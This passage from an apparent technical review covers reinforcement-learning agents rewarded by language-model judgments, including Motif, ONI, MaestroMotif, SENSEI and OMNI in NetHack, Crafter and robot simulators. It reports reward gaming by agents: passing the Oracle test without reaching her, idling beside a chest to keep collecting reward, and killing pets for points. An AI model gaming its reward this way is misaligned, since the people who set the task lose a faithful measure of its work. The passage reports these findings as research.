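Comparisons were the only method that worked in all four domains. Scores did almost as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Similarity did worst overall. However, this version used one fixed description of the goal, while ELLM suggests new goals as the situation changes.

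Zheng and colleagues found no such advantage in NetHack. One version of ONI has the language model label each message as helpful or unhelpful, and trains a classifier to predict the label. It matched Motif on every task they tried except finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. They also saw no significant gain from using comparisons in ONI. Unlike yes-or-no labels, comparisons can rank a rare treasure above a few gold pieces, but Zheng and colleagues suggest that this makes little difference early in the game, when the agents see only a small fraction of the possible messages.

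### Results in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on the game score and on four sparse-reward tasks, with ten random seeds per method. They compared it with the same PPO agent trained on the task reward alone, and with one that also received an RND bonus, whose weight they chose after trying six values. They also changed the game slightly so that the agent could eat the items it carried, which the standard version mostly prevents. This change makes their scores harder to compare with results from the unmodified game.

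On the score task, agents that received only Motif's intrinsic reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. Agents that received both rewards scored higher still and learned faster. RND added little. The Motif agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents whose recorded games supplied the messages, though those agents had trained for only 1 billion steps.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward can score higher than one trained on the score itself. The score measures exactly what the researchers wanted, but it can still be a poor reward to learn from. An agent can gain points quickly by rushing downstairs, and PPO may settle on this strategy even though the hero soon dies. Motif's reward also encourages fighting and exploring, which help the hero survive and earn more points later. This reward still depends indirectly on the score, because Llama 2 was prompted to favour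 events that raise it.

The results on the staircase tasks depended on how far the agent had to go. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, the agent learned fastest with Motif but ended with a higher success rate with RND. An agent trained with RND may have enough time to find a staircase on the first level by looking for unfamiliar places, while Motif also rewards the agent for fights and other events that do not bring it closer to the stairs.

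Neither RND nor training on the task reward alone succeeded on the third-level and fourth-level tasks. Motif made substantial progress with its intrinsic reward alone and did better when it also received the task reward. In a further comparison on the fourth-level task, some other methods also outperformed training on the task reward alone, but only when they received the task reward too.

Episodes normally end when the agent reaches the goal. This would give an agent trained only on intrinsic reward a reason to avoid the goal, since reaching it would earn nothing and stop all further reward. Klissarov and colleagues therefore let the intrinsic-only agents keep playing until the hero died.

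The hardest task was to find the Oracle, who appears below the fifth level in one branch of the dungeon. D'Oro reports in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that agents trained on either reward alone never passed the environment's test for this task, while agents trained on both passed about 30% of the time. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without demonstrations by human players. But most of these agents passed the test without travelling to the Oracle, so the 30% doesn't measure how often they reached her. The section on combining the two rewards examines what they did.

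Zheng and colleagues later reran Motif using its published code, with Llama 3.1 in place of Llama 2 and five seeds per method. Motif again did well on the third-level, fourth-level and Oracle tasks, and training on the task reward alone again failed on all three. This supports the original results, although two of the researchers, Mikael Henaff and Amy Zhang, had also worked on Motif.

Rewards from comparisons have a smaller advantage in some settings. Across the four domains that Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues studied, agents trained on these rewards had an average performance of 89.9, against 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. On the robot tasks, the labelling model needed further training first to achieve this result. The main benefit there was not having to design the reward by hand.

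### Rewards that anticipate progress

Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of Motif's success to which events it rewards. They took messages held out from training and ranked them by the reward each received. The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-ranked messages.

| Among the most preferred | Among the least preferred |
|---|---|
| "The door opens." | "You collapse under your load." |
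| "You find a hidden passage." | "Really attack Sneem?" |
| "You kill the newt!" | "Unknown command 'M'." |
| "You descend the stairs." | "You kick the kitten." |
| "You see here a runed dagger." | "Everything looks SO boring now." |
| "It's a wall." | "You swap places with your kitten." |

Most of the preferred messages report a victory, a useful object or a new place to explore. The least preferred include accidents, mistaken commands and attacks on friendly characters, such as Sneem and the hero's pet. The last row shows that the ranking is imperfect, since running into a wall achieves nothing and swapping places with a pet is harmless. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, whatever they described.

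Opening a door is valuable only because of what may lie behind it, such as a staircase or treasure. Klissarov and colleagues call a reward for such an event anticipatory, because the agent receives it when progress becomes likely, before the progress occurs. They cite a 2006 study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people gave similar rewards when teaching a learning program.

An agent trained on a sparse reward must learn which of its earlier actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the agent opens a door and, 100 steps later, reaches a staircase worth 50 points. Many of its actions in between were irrelevant, and it needs many episodes to learn that opening the door helped. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the door opens, so there are far fewer actions that could have led to the reward.

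Many algorithms deal with this problem by estimating a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from each state onward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the staircase in the example is worth about 18 points when the door opens, if the agent is sure to reach it. An agent normally must learn these values from experience. Klissarov and colleagues argue that Motif's reward already works partly like a value function, because the language model was trained on text in which doors and stairs lead to progress.

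This also distinguishes Motif from a novelty bonus, which shrinks as the rooms behind doors become familiar. Motif rewards opening a door, and still does so in new episodes after the agent has opened thousands.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues first tested this explanation in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The reward model gave high rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, although the environment rewarded only reaching the goal. An agent trained on the reward model reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with the environment's reward.

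They then compared the learned reward with value functions. For Wordle, they programmed a near-optimal player and estimated its value function from many simulated games. The learned reward correlated almost perfectly with this value function. For NetHack, they compared the reward with an agent's value function at different points in its training. The correlation increased as the agent improved, but never exceeded about 0.6. The learned reward therefore resembled a skilled player's expectations more than it resembled a beginner's expectations or the environment's own reward.

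The language model's anticipation comes from knowing the game's rules, as a variant of Wordle shows. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours that mark which letters are correct, and the model's judgments then correlated very poorly with the best player's value function. Its reward had been accurate in ordinary Wordle, but the new rules made its knowledge misleading. A game with unfamiliar rules could cause the same problem.

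In NetHack, even a perfect labelling model could not have supplied a complete value function. Motif's reward model takes only the message as input, so it gives the same reward for opening a door whether the hero is at full health or close to death, even though the true values of these states are very different. The agent can learn this difference only from what happens afterwards. This missing information, rather than bad judgment by the language model, may partly explain why the correlation in NetHack is only moderate.

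### How the agents played

The anticipatory rewards led to a different style of play. Klissarov and colleagues compared agents trained on the score, on Motif's intrinsic reward and on both. The agents trained only on the score descended the dungeon as quickly as they could, because reaching new levels and collecting the gold there raises the score. They soon met monsters that their inexperienced characters could not defeat.

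The agents trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and survived longer. The agents trained on both rewards learned to fight better than the score agents, then used this ability to go deeper and collect more gold. As a result, they died sooner than the Motif-only agents but got the highest scores.

The hero begins the game with a pet, usually a kitten or a little dog, which can fight monsters and pick up objects. Killing it earns the agent points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of cases (±0.6 percentage points). Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed it in 33.4% of cases (±25 percentage points) and still scored higher.

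Klissarov and colleagues see this as evidence that Motif's reward reflects human intuitions, since most people would not kill the pet unless the game forced them to. Kicking the kitten was among the least preferred events in the ranking of messages, which supports their view. However, Motif sets low rewards to zero, so an agent that kicks its kitten earns nothing but isn't penalized. The agents may have spared their pets mostly because they no longer had a reason to kill them.

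The large variation also means that the same reward led to quite different treatment of the pet in different runs. The preference depended on the prompt too. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to favour combat, a message about attacking the little dog was among those that rose furthest in the ranking.

A single reward of this kind also encourages one overall style of play, but a NetHack player needs to explore at some times and fight or retreat at others. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model's feedback to create a separate reward for each skill, starting from a plain-language description of the skill.

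## Choosing the labelling model, the prompt and the time of labelling

Motif gets all its labels from one 70-billion-parameter model, with one prompt, before the agent starts training. Later experiments varied the model, the prompt and the time of labelling. Labelling during training worked nearly as well and made recorded games unnecessary. On two NetHack tasks, a model about a ninth of the size did as well as the large one. The prompt had the most visible effect, because it determined what style of play the agent learned.

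### Labelling before or during training

Motif's recorded games came from agents that had trained for a billion steps to raise the score. This is awkward for a method meant for sparse rewards, because a new game may have no score that agents can learn from. Even on the staircase tasks, the messages used to build Motif's intrinsic reward came from agents trained on a much denser reward.

The play in the recorded games doesn't have to be very good. Klissarov and colleagues retrained Motif after discarding every pair that included an observation from an episode scoring above a set limit. With a limit of 700 points, about 100,000 pairs remained and the agents did almost as well as before. Performance collapsed with a limit of 400, but only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained, so the cause could be either the weaker play or the smaller number of labels.

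ONI, the system of Zheng and colleagues, needs no recorded games. It labels the messages that the agent itself encounters, in the following way:

1. The agent plays 480 games in parallel and learns with PPO.
2. When a message without a label appears, the training program adds it to a queue.
3. A separate process sends messages from the queue to a language model on another machine.
4. The labels go into a table as they arrive. In two of ONI's three versions, a reward model trains on them.
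5. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing and earns whatever rewards the current labels provide.

This arrangement is asynchronous, so the agent never waits for the language model. The queue is last-in, first-out, so the newest message goes to the model first. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for simplicity. Its advantage is that the model mostly labels messages the current policy encounters, while messages from earlier in training may stay in the queue indefinitely.

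A run of 2 billion steps takes 19 to 20 hours. In that time, Llama 3.1 8B, running on one GPU, labels about 810,000 messages, or about 12 per second. The games produce more than 28,000 steps per second, so the model typically processes no more than 0.04% of the observations. The labels still cover a much larger share of play, because the same messages keep recurring and ONI can reuse their labels.

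ONI kept roughly 80% to 95% of the speed of PPO alone, which ran at about 32,000 steps per second on this hardware. The speed fell to 30,000 with labelling, and to 26,000 when ONI also trained a classifier.

### Three ways to use the labels

Zheng and colleagues tested three versions of the reward. In the simplest, called retrieval, the language model labels each message as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and ONI looks the label up in a table *H*. For a message *c*, the reward is

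*r*(*c*) = *H*(*c*) if *c* is in the table, and 0 otherwise.

The classification version uses the same labels to train a small network, which estimates the probability *p*(*c*) that a message is helpful. The reward is

*r*(*c*) = 1 if *p*(*c*) > η, and 0 otherwise,

with the threshold η set at 0.5. Other thresholds gave similar results, as did using the probability itself as the reward. Each message has only one label, so the network's outputs end up close to 0 or 1 anyway.

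The ranking version asks for comparisons, as Motif does, and fits the same Bradley–Terry model. ONI's data keep changing, so it standardizes the rewards with a running average μ and standard deviation σ instead of fixed ones. If the reward model gives an observation *o* the score *s*(*o*), then

*z* = (*s*(*o*) − μ) / σ, and *r*(*o*) = *z* if *z* > 0, and 0 otherwise.

All three versions then reduce the reward for messages that have already appeared in the episode, as Motif does.

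Suppose the language model has labelled "You kill the newt!" as helpful, and the agent kills a jackal for the first time. With retrieval, the agent earns nothing until the label for the new message arrives. With classification, it will probably earn a reward of 1 immediately, because the two messages are similar. With ranking, it could earn more for the jackal than for the newt if the language model's comparisons favour killing stronger monsters.

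Zheng and colleagues compared these versions with Motif over five seeds. Classification matched Motif on every task except the Oracle one, and did slightly but consistently better than retrieval. They also trained agents on intrinsic reward alone and measured experience level, dungeon level, gold and area explored. Classification beat Motif on three of these four measures. It did so without the billion extra steps that Motif needs to collect messages, although its prompt contained the same hint about raising the score.

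Retrieval did well because much of the progress in early NetHack produces the same few messages. Once the model has labelled "You find a hidden passage.", the table gives the right reward whenever that message appears. Many of the other labels seem redundant. When Zheng and colleagues gave the language model four GPUs instead of one, it labelled about twice as many messages, but performance on the score and Oracle tasks didn't change significantly.

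They then kept only 1% of the labels. Retrieval did much worse, while classification did about as well as before. The lookup table gives no reward for a message whose label is missing, but a network can estimate the label from similar messages. This would matter more in a game whose captions vary, because a lookup table would be almost useless if the same event were described differently each time.

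The time of labelling made a much larger difference in an experiment by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues. They wanted to do without Motif's episodic count, since many games have no convenient messages to count, so they showed the language model pairs of short observation sequences and prompted it to avoid repetitive ones. The agents did about as well in NetHack as agents with the count when the labels were collected during training, but performance collapsed when they were collected beforehand.

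Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues attribute the collapse to the policy changing during training. The old games used to train a reward model contain the kinds of repetition that earlier agents fell into, but the new agent may find others. Motif's count reduces the reward for any repeated message, whether or not that message appeared in the old games. This may be why Motif works with labels collected in advance.

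### Large and small labelling models

The labelling model needs some knowledge of the game. When Klissarov and colleagues prompted FLAN-T5 XXL, an older Google model, for information about NetHack, its output described the game as a first-person shooter. Llama 2 70B correctly described the game's history, goal and permanent death.

They also compared the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On the third-level staircase task, agents succeeded more often with rewards from larger models. On the Oracle task, agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter model passed the environment's test much more consistently than those trained with either smaller model.

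Zheng and colleagues, however, reran Motif with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on the score and Oracle tasks over five seeds. They concluded that the smaller model was sufficient and used it in all their later experiments.

The most likely explanation is that Llama 3.1 is better than Llama 2 at every size. Judging whether a short message describes progress in the early game doesn't require much knowledge, and the 8-billion-parameter version may already be large enough. Motif also sets the lower half of the rewards to zero, so two models whose labels differ only in how they rank bad events will produce nearly the same reward.

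The rerun was also too small to rule out a difference. It did not include the third-level staircase task, where model size had mattered for Llama 2. The two comparisons shared only the Oracle task, where success depends on whether an agent happens to discover a particular strategy. With five seeds, the rerun could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the larger model.

A smaller model saves a lot of computation. In ONI, Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 40,000 messages per GPU-hour, while Llama 2 70B labelled about 1,400 pairs per GPU-hour for Motif. The setups differed, and a pair takes longer to judge than a single message, but model size probably accounts for much of this thirtyfold gap.

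The kind of answer a model has to give also affects how capable it needs to be. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding a simulated robot arm. In one, PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, judged images, and a reward model was trained on its preferences. In the other, a larger model wrote a program to calculate the reward.

| Source of the reward | Model | Extra help | Success rate |
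|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between images | PaliGemma | None | 72% (±8) |
| Program that reads images | GPT-4o | None | 0% (±1) |
| Program that reads images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% (±7) |
| Program that reads the robot's sensors | Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% (±3) |
| Program that reads the robot's sensors | GPT-4o | None | 5% (±3) |
| Program that reads the robot's sensors | GPT-4o | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% (±6) |

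Programs worked as well as preferences only when GPT-4o wrote them with extra help. However, "None" may make PaliGemma look better than it was. On one of the three robot tasks, sweeping an object into a hole, its labels led to a success rate of only 15% before the researchers trained it further. If 72% is an average over the three tasks, PaliGemma would have needed almost perfect results on the other two to reach that average without further training.

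### Steering the agent with the prompt

Klissarov and colleagues tried a "zero-knowledge" prompt, which left out Motif's usual sentence about raising the score, so the model had to infer what counts as good play. Agents trained on the resulting reward alone still did well on the score task. Adding the sentence back improved scores considerably.

They then replaced the sentence with instructions that favoured a particular style of play. The table compares each agent with one trained using the zero-knowledge prompt, with results averaged over five seeds.

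| Instruction | Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer agents that maximize their gold | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | Descents | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Prefer agents that engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

The new rewards were partly anticipatory, like those from the usual prompt. With the gold instruction, the messages that rose furthest in the ranking included "You hear someone counting money." and "The door resists!", presumably because gold could be behind the door. With the instruction to descend, the messages that rose furthest included ones about doors and recovered sight, so the agent had more incentive to explore each level thoroughly. None mentioned stairs, perhaps because messages about stairs already ranked too high to rise much.

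The combat instruction had side effects. The message about attacking the little dog rose sharply in the ranking, and so did others such as "The goblin hits!" and "The jackal bites!", which describe injuries to the hero. The instruction favoured combat without specifying the opponent or the outcome, and Llama 2 applied it broadly. The ranking alone doesn't show whether these agents attacked their pets more often.

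Each prompt also contained prohibitions, such as the combat prompt's instruction never to prefer agents that collect gold. Because Motif sets low rewards to zero, this prohibition can stop the agent from earning reward for picking up gold, but it can't penalise the agent for doing so.

Zheng and colleagues used almost the same instructions to test whether a reward reflects the meaning of a goal or only its words. One goal was to collect gold without fighting, and the other was to fight without collecting gold. They compared ONI's retrieval version with a simplified form of ELLM that represents a text by adding up the embeddings of its words. The simplified ELLM had done nearly as well as ONI on the standard tasks.

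The simplified ELLM produced two agents that collected about the same amount of gold and killed about the same number of monsters. Both goals mention gold and combat, and a sum of word embeddings barely reflects whether "never" applies to gold or to combat. With ONI, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

However, ONI's prompt included not only the goal but also four example messages with their correct labels, which the researchers changed to suit each goal. For the gold agent, they marked a message about killing a goblin as unhelpful and one about finding five gold pieces as helpful. The simplified ELLM received no examples, so part of ONI's advantage may have come from these examples.

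Information in the prompt can also correct a model's mistaken assumptions. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues added hints about the new rules to the prompt for their altered version of Wordle, the correlation with the best player's value function rose back to about its level in the ordinary game.

The effects of small changes in wording are harder to predict. One rewording of Motif's usual prompt made no significant difference on the score task but led to a completely different strategy on the Oracle task.

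### A separate reward for each skill

MaestroMotif, the system of Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, switches between several learned rewards during a game. Its designers described five skills in a sentence or two each:

- The Discoverer explores the current level, fights and collects items.
- The Descender looks for stairs down.
- The Ascender looks for stairs up.
- The Merchant trades with shopkeepers.
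- The Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed.

For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B compares pairs of observations according to that skill's description, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. The same pair can therefore have opposite labels for different skills, since arriving on a deeper level is good for the Descender and bad for the Ascender.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes the code that decides when each skill can start, when it should stop and which one comes next during training. A single neural network learns all five skills. It receives the current skill as part of its input and is trained on that skill's reward. After training, a user can describe a new task in ordinary language, and the larger model writes a program that chooses among the skills without training the network further.

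The language model needed more information to judge individual skills than to judge play in general. A message rarely reveals whether the hero has just changed levels, for example. MaestroMotif therefore added the dungeon level and experience level to each observation, along with how they had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without these statistics, its performance fell to about 30% of normal. It also did worse with only the games played by agents, without the added recordings of human games.

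MaestroMotif tests its agent on three kinds of interaction with shops and altars and on reaching three places: the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon; Minetown, a settlement inside the Mines; and Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives. Motif was trained separately for each task, with a reward based on a description of the task. Another agent was trained with PPO on the task reward plus the game score.

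| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | PPO with task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Items with price identified | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

The last three rows show average numbers, not success rates. MaestroMotif also completed 7% to 25% of attempts at three longer tasks, which Motif never completed. One of these required the agent to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after becoming hungry, and then travel to Delphi.

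MaestroMotif had an advantage because the same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks. The Merchant skill helps with transactions, for instance, and the prompts explained how the dungeon's branches connect. To test whether this knowledge was enough by itself, they gave Motif's labelling model all the information in MaestroMotif's prompts. Motif still reached the Gnomish Mines only 9% of the time. Apparently the agent couldn't benefit from the extra information through a single reward, because it would still have had to learn when each part applied.

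The skills also had to learn together. When the researchers trained each skill in separate episodes, most failed to improve their own rewards. A Merchant that starts every game on the first level has to find a shop before it can practise trading. In the full system, the Discoverer and Descender learned first, and the program activated the Merchant only after they had brought the hero to a shopkeeper.

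Larger models did better at writing the programs that select skills. This finding is separate from the comparisons of labelling models because the researchers varied only the model that wrote the code.

### Judging images instead of captions

Motif, ONI and MaestroMotif rely on NetHack's text messages. In games without such messages, a vision-language model can judge the screen directly, as in SIMA 2 and GameBoyWorlds.

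*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) adapted Motif's comparisons to images. GPT-4 receives a short description of the environment and chooses the more interesting of two images. A reward model then learns from these choices using Motif's method. The agent also trains a world model, which learns to predict how interesting each simulated state will be.

The images come from an agent that explores without any task reward. This agent uses Plan2Explore, a method that trains several prediction models and rewards the agent for going where they disagree. SENSEI therefore avoids Motif's dependence on agents trained with a dense reward. It also keeps the disagreement as a second source of reward:

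exploration reward = interestingness + β × disagreement

The weight β is small while the agent is in a dull state and larger once the predicted interestingness passes a threshold. This encourages the agent to go somewhere interesting first, such as next to a key, and then try something whose result it can't predict, such as picking up the key.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in two small MiniHack tasks, which use NetHack's rules, and in Robodesk, where a simulated robot arm can move objects on a desk. One MiniHack task requires the agent to find a key and unlock a room, and the other requires it to bring a key to a chest. Over ten seeds, SENSEI agents picked up keys, opened doors and completed both tasks more often than Plan2Explore agents. Neither kind of agent received any reward for doing so. In Robodesk, SENSEI agents interacted more with most of the objects than agents trained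 with Plan2Explore or RND, though this comparison used only three seeds.

The disagreement reward was essential. Without it, the agent often carried the key to the chest but then stood beside it without opening it. Standing there with the key counted as interesting, so the agent kept earning reward, whereas opening the chest would have ended the episode.

The agents also learned the actual tasks faster after exploring. In the locked-room task, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues say SENSEI was about 100 times faster. That would mean SENSEI needed roughly 200,000 steps, which apparently excludes the million steps of exploration beforehand. With those included, SENSEI would be less than 20 times faster. Part of the advantage also comes from SENSEI's world model, which PPO lacks.

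The description of the environment mattered less than the quality of the judgments. In Robodesk, the agents interacted with objects about as often when GPT-4 wrote its own description from an image as when the researchers wrote it. SENSEI did better with an artificial annotator that made no mistakes, so a stronger vision-language model would probably help. Objects hidden from view made the labels less reliable, so Sancaktar and colleagues showed GPT-4 the desk from two camera angles, although the agent saw only one.

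A model that judges text well may have trouble with unfamiliar images. PaliGemma's labels had worked poorly on the robot task, so Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues used GPT-4o to write captions for images from that task and trained PaliGemma to reproduce the captions. About 100 captioned images were enough to improve the robot's success rate considerably, and PaliGemma lost little of its performance on general tests of image understanding. When they instead trained PaliGemma to choose the robot's actions, any large improvement on the task came with a severe loss of its other abilities.

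More recent systems use images to measure progress towards a stated goal. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains two reward models on a vision-language model's preferences. One scores a single image, and the other compares consecutive images to tell whether the agent has moved closer to the goal or further away. In tests on control problems, robot tasks and Minecraft, this combination consistently outperformed earlier methods of learning rewards from vision-language models.

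A vision-language model might replace a novelty bonus. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 500-frame video of an agent exploring one corner of a maze, followed by single frames from another episode. Gemini correctly identified the frames from a distant part of the maze as new. The researchers suggest using such judgments as an intrinsic reward, but they did not test whether an agent could learn from them.

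## Choosing what to practise by a model's sense of what is interesting

Unlike Motif and its successors, OMNI uses a language model's judgments to choose which tasks the agent practises, not to set its reward. Zhang and colleagues designed it for environments with far more tasks than an agent could try. Most of these tasks are too hard for a beginner, and many of the rest are small variations on something the agent can already do.

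A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks to train on, and in what order. It can avoid hard tasks by following learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate. If the agent has never made an iron pickaxe, its success rate on that task stays at zero and the curriculum spends little time on it. But learning progress doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly new ways. The agent improves at each new arrangement, so the curriculum keeps choosing more of them.

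### Measuring learning progress

OMNI extends a curriculum that Ingmar Kanitscheider and others tested in Minecraft in 2021. At fixed intervals during training, the program tests the agent on every task and corrects the results for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate *s* and random play succeeds at a rate *b*, the corrected rate is

*u* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This is 0 for an agent that does no better than random play and 1 for an agent that always succeeds. Two running averages follow the corrected rate, one faster than the other:

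- fast average = 0.1 × *u* + 0.9 × previous fast average
- slow average = 0.1 × fast average + 0.9 × previous slow average

Suppose the corrected rate jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. After ten tests the fast average is 0.33 and the slow one is 0.15, and after fifty they are 0.50 and 0.48. The gap opens while the agent improves and closes once it stops improving. OMNI uses the absolute value of the gap, so a task also gets more practice when the agent starts to forget it.

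Before comparing the averages, OMNI passes each of them through a function that stretches low success rates:

*f*(*p*) = 0.9*p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − 2*p*))

learning progress = |*f*(fast average) − *f*(slow average)|

A gap between 0 and 0.1 then counts as 0.5, while a gap between 0.8 and 0.9 counts as about 0.015. The first few successes on a hard task therefore lead to much more practice than the last improvements on an easy one.

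Testing the agent on every task takes too much computation when there are many tasks. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) predicts the success rates instead. Its agent is a language model, and a second copy of the model learns to estimate from a goal's description how likely the agent is to achieve it. Learning progress is the difference between the current estimate and the estimate from an earlier version of the predictor. Success on one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar meanings, so the agent doesn't have to attempt them all. In a text-based game, MAGELLAN's agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless the researchers sorted the goals into groups by hand. MAGELLAN reduces the computation needed to measure learning progress, but an agent could still spend its time on trivial goals if it is improving at them.

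### Filtering out the boring tasks

OMNI adds a model of interestingness, a language model that judges which tasks people would find new and worth learning. The program first marks the task with the agent's highest success rate as interesting. It then asks the language model which remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can already do this one, and labels those as boring. It repeats both steps on the unlabelled tasks until every task has a label.

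In Crafter, for example, the first task might be "collect wood". The language model then filters out "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as uninteresting, so the next task might be "place table". Without the filter, the next task might have been "collect 2 wood".

The labels change how often the agent practises each task:

sampling weight = weight from learning progress × 1 if the task is interesting, or × 0.001 if it is boring

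The program divides each weight by the total to get a probability. Suppose there are 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, and the agent is making equal progress on all of them. Without the filter, the interesting tasks get 15/105 of the practice, or 14%. With it, they get 15/(15 + 90 × 0.001), or 99%.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Zhang and colleagues used three sets of tasks in Crafter, after removing the need to eat, drink and fight. They counted the 15 achievements unrelated to survival as interesting. The 90 boring tasks required repeating one of these a set number of times, such as collecting five pieces of coal. The other 1,023 were imaginary tasks at which the agent always failed, standing in for tasks far beyond its ability. GPT-3 chose the interesting tasks.

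In BabyAI, GPT-4 chose which tasks to practise. There were 1,364 tasks, each consisting of one to five instructions in sequence, such as going to an object and then opening a door. In both environments, the researchers trained agents for 100 million steps with ten seeds per method, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table shows the medians.

| Measure | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
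|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: tasks learned, out of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: average success rate | 3% | 42% | 56% |
| Crafter: average success rate on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, out of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| BabyAI: average success rate | 0.47% | 0.59% | 0.75% |

The OMNI agents in Crafter learned nearly 70 boring tasks that they had hardly practised, more than the agents that practised them regularly did. This is probably because the harder interesting tasks include the boring ones. For example, an agent has to collect several pieces of wood and stone to make iron tools.

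The gains in BabyAI were much smaller in absolute terms, because most of the tasks were long sequences that no agent learned. On tasks with one or two instructions, OMNI's average success rate reached almost 16%.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an "oracle", a filter they wrote by hand. Agents trained with the two filters did about equally well in both environments. However, the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and GPT-3's prompt included worked examples of the same decision. In one example, an agent can already collect wood, and the correct answers mark collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting. GPT-3 could match the oracle by following these examples, even if it had not absorbed a wider human sense of what is interesting.

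A simpler filter grouped tasks whose descriptions had similar embeddings and treated a task as boring if the agent had already learned another from its group. On this problem, agents learned about as much over 30 million steps with this filter as with GPT-3.

The language model had a clear advantage only when the researchers added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The embedding filter tended to treat these as new because their descriptions were longer. It could also wrongly class "collect coal" as a repeat of "collect wood" because the wording is so similar. GPT-3 rated compound tasks as adding little for an agent that could already do each part separately, although the Crafter prompt has no examples of compound tasks. With GPT-3 as the filter, agents learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle.

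### Inventing tasks in a kitchen

The experiments in Crafter and BabyAI used fixed lists of tasks. In AI2-THOR's simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks during training. GPT-4 received a list of tasks the agent completed more than 60% of the time and a list of tasks the agent had tried but could not yet do. It then proposed three more that should be interesting and learnable. The learning-progress curriculum chose among the tasks collected so far.

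GPT-4 also wrote the success check for each task as a series of states the kitchen had to reach in order. For "Slice the potato with the knife", first the potato must be visible, then the knife, and then the potato must be sliced. The check doesn't test whether the agent used the knife.

Over ten seeds and 1 million steps, OMNI agents learned a median of 13 tasks. A task counted as learned if its success rate was above 60%. Agents trained on random tasks learned 2 with the learning-progress curriculum and none with uniform sampling.

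This result is weak evidence that interestingness mattered. The random tasks could require up to ten states in sequence, and most were too hard, so GPT-4 might have done better simply by proposing easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had sampled, so the three counts refer to different tasks.

Some of the random tasks also had misleading instructions. The researchers generated the code for these tasks first, then had GPT-4 translate it into English for the agent. In one published example, the code checks for a knife in the pot, but GPT-4's translation says to put a spatula in the pot and the knife in the microwave. An agent that followed these instructions would fail the check.

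### Generating the environment too

An agent in AI2-THOR can only learn tasks that its kitchen allows. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended OMNI so that a language model also writes the program for the world in which each task takes place. The agent controls a small wheeled robot in a physics simulator. Their system repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a random task from an archive of earlier attempts and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, both learned and failed. A language model reads these and proposes a new task.
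2. The language model writes the code for the world, the reward, the end of the episode and the success check. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. Another query compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. The system discards the task if the model finds it uninteresting.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already learned.
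5. The success check determines whether the agent has learned the task. If it hasn't, the language model revises the environment and the agent tries again, up to a set limit.
6. The task goes into the archive as learned or failed.

The second check on interestingness is useful because the model is shown only a small part of the archive when it proposes a task, so it may repeat an earlier one. Faldor and colleagues also give the Motif researchers' reason, that judging an idea is often easier than producing a good one.

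The archive lets the system build on earlier results. In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then combined the two into a harder bridge. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not include pushing. Agents in this run learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only one.

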